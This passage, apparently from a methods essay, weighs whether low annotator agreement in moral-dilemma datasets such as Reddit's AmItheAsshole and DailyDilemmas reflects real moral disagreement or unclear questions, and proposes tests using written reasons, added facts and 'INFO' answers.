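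Chen and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence. They had 2,159 people each judge two of the dilemmas and rate their confidence on a four-point scale. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 2,394 (55%) of their 4,318 first verdicts, even though most of the dilemmas had divided the forum.

About a quarter of the participants then labelled each dilemma's topic and gave their verdict again, without learning what anyone else thought. They changed 34 of 1,070 verdicts (3.2%). If they had chosen at random each time, with a 34% chance of siding with the minority (the average minority share on the forum), about 45% would have changed.

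This consistency is good evidence that people were not just guessing, but weaker evidence that their moral views were settled, because they answered twice within minutes and could remember their first verdict. Repeat labels collected weeks apart are usually less consistent. Participants who saw how many commenters had disagreed with them changed 8.9% of their verdicts, so some were open to persuasion.

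### Whether low agreement on verdicts is a defect

Supryadi and colleagues say that slight agreement is to be expected for subjective questions about values. This view is reasonable because researchers who collect dilemmas look for situations with something to be said on both sides. If everyone gave the same verdict, the researchers might suspect that they had picked easy cases. The DailyDilemmas annotators also show that people can understand a situation in much the same way and still disagree about what to do.

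One objection is that researchers can use subjectivity to explain away almost any result. Vague questions, overlapping answers and careless participants also produce low kappas. If researchers treat high agreement as a sign of quality and low agreement as a sign of moral depth, no result could count against their data. A kappa of 0.19 doesn't show whether Indonesians are divided over these questions or the questions are unclear.

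How much low agreement matters also depends on what the labels are for. If researchers use the majority's verdict as the correct answer for training or testing a program, low agreement is a defect whatever its cause. If they want to describe the range of opinion, low agreement is a legitimate finding, but they still need to show that the annotators disagree about the moral question. Low agreement on whether values conflict would be more worrying, because researchers need that judgement to decide which texts are dilemmas.

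One explanation to rule out is that annotators disagree because they fill in missing facts differently. Ana may refuse to lie for her friend because she assumes the friend skips work every month, while Ben agrees to lie because he assumes there was a family emergency. They might give the same verdict if they assumed the same facts. Asking them again in a month wouldn't reveal this, since each may make the same assumption every time.

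Written reasons could reveal it if Ana and Ben had to state their assumptions as well as which value they put first. Chen and colleagues made explanations optional and received one for 64% of the judgements. They classified the reasons but could not tell from them why people kept or changed their verdicts. Requiring reasons before participants see anyone else's answer would work better, though people may still invent a justification for a verdict they reached by instinct.

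A more direct test is to add the missing fact. One group could read the original request and another a version stating that the friend had been hungover. If the second group agrees much more, the original was unclear. If it is just as divided, that missing fact did not cause the disagreement, although another might have.

Studies could also let participants say that they need more information. Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole can answer "INFO", and about 4.5% of verdicts in the larger collection behind Chen and colleagues' sample were "INFO". The researchers excluded those answers when they calculated how divided each post was, which makes sense for measuring opinion. But they may be the most useful answers for judging whether a dilemma is clear enough to use. "I need more facts" should be a separate answer from "both options are defensible", because someone can know all the relevant facts and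 still find the choice evenly balanced.

Larger samples would show how divided people are, but not why they disagree. If five votes split 3–2, the share of the population favouring the answer with three votes could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If 100 votes split 60–40, the range for the leading answer is about 50% to 70%.

Larger samples would also let researchers compare groups, which is a better use of Jensen–Shannon divergence than comparing single answers. Suppose 80% of older people and 20% of younger people would lie for the friend. With equal numbers in each group, the combined vote is 50–50 and the divergence between the groups is 0.28 in base 2. If both groups were evenly split, the combined vote would be the same but the divergence would be 0. If a difference like the first appeared across many dilemmas, it would be hard to attribute to careless answers. It could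 still come from different assumptions about the facts, so researchers would also need to know people's reasons.
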